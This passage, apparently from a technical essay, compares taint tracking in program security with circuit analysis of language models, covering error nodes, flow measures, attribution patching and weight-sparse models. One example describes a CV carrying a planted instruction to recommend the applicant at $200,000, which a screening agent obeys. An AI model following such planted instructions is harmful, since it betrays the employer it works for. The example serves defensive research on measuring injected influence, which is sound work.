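| Inactive feature | Assignment on the side not taken | The feature plays no role | Also label what that side would have assigned |

This is an argument by analogy, and it fits some rows better than others.

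An error node has a known value but no incoming edges, much like the result of an uninstrumented function. The graph in effect applies one of the possible rules for such a function, which is to assume that no information passes through it.

A graph with fixed attention is like an information-flow tracker that ignores branches. Its guarantee resembles explicit secrecy, which also takes the decisions in a run as given. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which applies information-flow theory to AI agents, describes explicit secrecy as weakest where data and control are interchangeable. Attention fits that description because the residual stream supplies both the content being copied and the queries and keys that determine where it is copied from.

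But the gap is easier to close for attention than for a branch. An attention head can access the values at all earlier positions and only assigns weights to them, so it works more like a multiplexer. Researchers can treat the selection as one more input, as they do in QK attributions.

Inactive features are also easier to analyze than skipped code. Russo and Sabelfeld's proof concerns monitors that track only the instructions a run executes, but an ordinary transformer uses all its layers on every prompt. Researchers can therefore calculate the input to every inactive feature, including the "can't answer" feature that a famous name suppresses. They can then list the features that would switch on if a given active feature were removed. The list could be very long, so they would have to rank it by how much each feature would affect the output.

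### Taint tracking around language models

Published work that connects the two fields mostly tracks data around a language model instead of inside it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) applies the union rule to a whole model call, so the response gets the labels of every message and tool description in the input. This is safe but may be too cautious. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) follows labels from one step of an agent to the next, and passes a label on only if the earlier text causally contributed to the later text. *Neutaint* (2019) uses a neural network to track taint in an ordinary program. It trains the network to imitate the program, then uses the network to estimate which inputs influence which outputs.

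*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) makes the most direct link between information-flow rules and circuit analysis. It calls label propagation through language models an open problem and proposes three ways to improve on the union rule: measuring how much information an output carries about each input, intervening on inputs, and tracking labels through a faithful mechanistic explanation of the model. The third would require a circuit that leaves out no important flow, so it depends on solving the coverage problem first.

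### The union rule on a three-layer graph

A small invented graph shows what happens when we apply the union rule to an error node. Feature A in the first layer has edges to two of the ten features in the second layer, and those two have edges to three of the ten features in the third. The second layer also has an error node with edges to all ten third-layer features.

If the error doesn't depend on A, A influences three of the ten third-layer features. But the error may depend on A, so the union rule gives the error A's label and passes that label to all ten. The same reasoning applies to every other first-layer feature, so a single error node is enough to give every third-layer feature every label. Because of this over-tainting, the labels no longer distinguish the third-layer features from one another.

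To find out which features A really affects, researchers can remove A in the original model and measure the error again. They can then calculate how much the input to each third-layer feature changes. Suppose they find the following:

| Third-layer feature | Change through tracked features | Change through the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | at most 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.2 | at most 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.6 | at most 0.05 |
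| 4 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 5 to 10 | 0 | at most 0.05 each |

If we ignore changes below 0.5, A influences four features. The graph with a fixed error omitted feature 4, and the union rule added six features that barely respond. The union rule is still useful for showing where influence could pass, but circuit analysis requires measuring how much influence passes.

This test takes about one extra run for each removed feature, which is practical for the few features that a paper names. The result holds only for that removal on that prompt. A guarantee for every possible change would need worst-case bounds, which tend to grow quickly from layer to layer. Choosing the cut-off also takes judgement, because a change of 0.05 can switch on a feature that is just below its threshold.

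### Measuring flow instead of labelling it

Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, replace labels with magnitudes for a whole language model. Any token in a prompt may influence any later token, so ordinary labels soon cover almost everything. The researchers instead imagine adding a little random noise to the vectors of some words in the prompt, and ask how much the model's next token would reveal about the noise. Their measure is

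flow = ½ · Σᵢ log₂(1 + τλᵢ)

where τ is the variance of the noise and λᵢ is how strongly the output distribution responds to noise in direction i. A direction with τλ = 3 adds one bit, and a direction that the output ignores adds nothing.

In one example, an AI agent screens job applicants, and a CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the candidate at a salary of $200,000. The agent obeys. An estimated 82 bits flow into its recommendation from the planted instruction, 27 from the employer's real criteria and 16 from the rest of the text. Plain labels would show only that all three may have influenced the recommendation.

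Štorek and colleagues proved that, for small enough noise, the measure underestimates the true flow by at most an error that becomes negligible as the noise shrinks. The guarantee doesn't extend to large changes. A head with saturated attention hardly responds to a small change, so the measure could be low even if replacing the words would redirect the head. In their tests on agents, they used the scores to rank tokens, not to measure flow in bits. The ranking found nearly all of the planted or private text, but it doesn't show how that text affected the output.

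### Bounding what a search missed

A circuit search also needs a way to estimate what it has discarded. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, developed one for searches that rank components with gradients. Such searches are attractive because testing every component separately can be impossibly expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron activations, and an exhaustive search would need a separate run for each. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once:

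estimated effect = (value on another prompt − value on this prompt) · gradient of the output score

This takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Researchers can then test the highest-ranked components individually and find any whose estimates are too high. They will miss components whose estimates are far too low, because those don't rank high enough to be tested.

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of such misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One is saturated attention. They fixed this by recalculating the attention weights with the replaced query or key and using gradients only for the later steps. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra runs.

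The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, so its total effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10 percent, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues blocked the gradient through one layer at a time and averaged the sizes of the resulting estimates. They call the method with both corrections AtP∗.

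Even AtP∗ can miss components, so they also tested the remainder. They set aside the 1,024 highest-ranked components and replaced the values of random groups of the others. For each remaining component n, they calculated

effect of n ≈ (average effect of groups with n) − (average effect of groups without n)

The same random groups work for every component. A statistical test uses the averages and their spread to calculate an upper limit, such as "with 99 percent confidence, no remaining component has an effect larger than θ". In one of two experiments, the search had missed a fairly large component, and the limit indicated its size reasonably early. In the other, the search had missed nothing large, and the limit kept falling as the researchers tested more groups.

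This is close to what Smaragdakis calls empirical soundness, because it measures what the analysis misses. But it assumes that effects roughly add up, and backup components violate that assumption. Suppose two components can each do the same job, so replacing either one has no effect, but replacing both changes the score by 1. If each random group includes a component with probability 0.1, groups that contain the first also contain the second 10 percent of the time, so the estimated effect of each is only 0.1. A low limit on individual effects therefore doesn't rule out a large joint effect.

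### Accounting for all the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues try to avoid leaving anything out by decomposing the model's weights. In their small language model, they split all 24 weight matrices in the attention and MLP layers, leaving only the embedding and unembedding whole. Each matrix becomes

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece responds to one direction v in its input and writes in one direction u. Δ, the difference between the true matrix and the sum of the pieces, is an error term for weights. As with error nodes, the equation holds no matter how good the pieces are. The decomposition uses about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and on average 205 of those used matter at a given token position.

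Without Δ, all the pieces together give a prediction loss of 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model. The difference is small, but the original had already reached 2.72 after 82 percent of its training. Keeping only the pieces rated clearly important at each position gives a loss of 3.02, which the original reached after 8 percent of its training. The pieces together cover nearly all the weights, but the short lists of important ones cover much less of the model's behaviour.

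The method also strictly defines an unimportant piece. A second network gives every piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at each position. Each piece's strength may then take any value from g to 1, and the model's output should stay almost the same for every allowed combination. This requirement has the same form as noninterference, with the allowed strengths corresponding to the secret. Since nobody can test every combination, Bushnaq and colleagues train with random combinations and with ones that an optimizer chooses to change the output as much as possible.

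On the prompt "The princess lost", how accurate a graph appears depends heavily on the test. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the next word. A graph with six pieces gives it 0.895 when everything else is off. The graph looks sensible, with one path carrying the information that a princess is female to the word "lost" and another detecting the verb and promoting a pronoun. But when the optimizer chooses how strongly the omitted pieces act, the probability of "her" falls below 0.0005. A graph with 150 pieces, selected with this stricter test, still gives "her" a probability of 0.443 under it.

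The six pieces can produce the answer, but they don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. The damaging combinations may never occur in normal use, so the test doesn't show that all 150 pieces are equally important. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, because an optimizer can combine many tiny accidental effects into a large one. Their full decomposition is far from completely robust. Its KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 with 20 steps of optimization and 40.2 with 320.

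Researchers can combine explanations if each circuit is robust, meaning that it still works when other parts of the model are on. If one set of pieces explains the model's answer to one prompt and a second set explains its answer to another, the union of the two sets should work for both prompts, because adding one set should not disturb the answer that the other explains. A circuit that works only when everything else is off may fail when combined with another.

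Even a complete list of weights would not fully explain the computation. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate the model's output from their attribution graphs alone. Each edge summarizes a nonlinear interaction with one number for one prompt, so the graph shows how strongly one piece influenced another but not the function that connects them.

### Changing the model to make it easier to analyze

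TaintDroid's designers avoided part of the native-code problem by not letting apps load their own native libraries. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI took a similar approach to language models. They trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 in 1,000 weights was nonzero.

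They then tested 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could while keeping the loss at a target level, and replaced the removed nodes' activations with their averages over the training text. A node is very small, such as a single neuron or one channel of an attention head. At the same loss, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

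One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges in total, so even this circuit leaves out most of their connections.

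Another circuit determines how many brackets a nested list needs at the end. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The full model made these mistakes, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is better evidence than a circuit score because the prediction was tested on new inputs and on the intact model.

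In a sparse model, a zero weight guarantees no direct connection. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* calls this certainty the method's big advantage. The certainty makes the union rule more informative, but only over short distances. If every node fed four others and no paths met, a label would reach 4⁵ = 1,024 nodes after five steps.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them to match the most capable models. In early experiments, the researchers linked a sparse model to an existing ordinary one, so that changing the sparse model's "type of quotation mark" signal also shifted the ordinary model's answer.

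Sparse weights don't remove the need for stand-in values either. Gao and colleagues preferred averages to values from a paired prompt, which can miss part of a circuit. In one task, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. Both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, and the test misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Averages reveal that part, but the researchers accept that using them is an imperfect test of faithfulness. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* replicates their main results and presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't match what the models compute.

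### Where the comparison breaks down

A security tool can use a taint label without explaining what the program does, for example by blocking an outgoing message that carries a location label. Circuit analysis requires more than finding that one part may influence another, because researchers also want to know how large each part's effect is and what information it carries. A perfect tracker for GPT-2 small would report only that both names in an indirect-object prompt influence the answer, which was already clear.

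Many pairs of variables in a program have no influence on each other, so a rule can require exactly zero influence. Influence in an ordinary transformer is a matter of degree, and Štorek and colleagues consider noninterference too strong a requirement for language models. Taint rules that never miss a flow still miss none when combined, but the small effects that a circuit omits can add up. If a circuit omits 200 parts that each change a logit by less than 0.01, together they could change it by almost 2.

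Taint tracking also doesn't change the values in a program. Circuit researchers usually have to intervene on a part to learn what it does, and self-repair can then hide the part's importance, as Kramár and colleagues also warn. Programs have redundancy too, since the OR of two 1s stays 1 if either input changes to 0. But an OR gate has only four possible inputs, so anyone can check its rule on all of them, whereas the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, which is too many to test.

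A taint tracker follows the program that actually runs. A graph of transcoder features describes a substitute for the model, which may skip steps that the model takes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows such skipping in a toy model with a known mechanism. Labels that follow the substitute perfectly could therefore be wrong about the model.

Security researchers can sometimes change the computation to fit the label. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* describes a method that finds which messages influenced a model's response, then generates a new response from those messages alone. The new response needs only those messages' labels because the model received no other input. Running a circuit alone doesn't solve the corresponding problem in interpretability, because researchers want to explain the original model.

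### What to disclose about each omitted part

A paper that proposes a circuit could report the following, as far as each item applies to the part it omits:

- *What the analysis assumes about the part, and how much of the behaviour depends on it.* A tracker needs a rule for every function it can't observe, and the soundiness proposal asks researchers to measure the effect of what they ignore as well as name it.
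- *How much an error term changes when researchers remove the named features from the original model.* The union rule shows only that the error could carry their influence.
- *Whether the result still holds when the model recalculates attention patterns and other fixed values.* Otherwise the analysis may miss influence on what the model selects, just as a tracker that ignores branches misses implicit flows.
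- *Which inactive features the researchers checked, and with which comparison prompts.* A skipped branch can affect the result because the program skipped it.
- *Which stand-in values the researchers used, and what information these share with the original ones.* Noninterference compares runs that differ in the secret, so a comparison can't detect the influence of anything that stays the same in both runs.
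- *An upper limit on the effect of any single discarded component, and the effect of replacing discarded components in groups.* The first measures what the search missed, and the second can reveal backups and small effects that add up.
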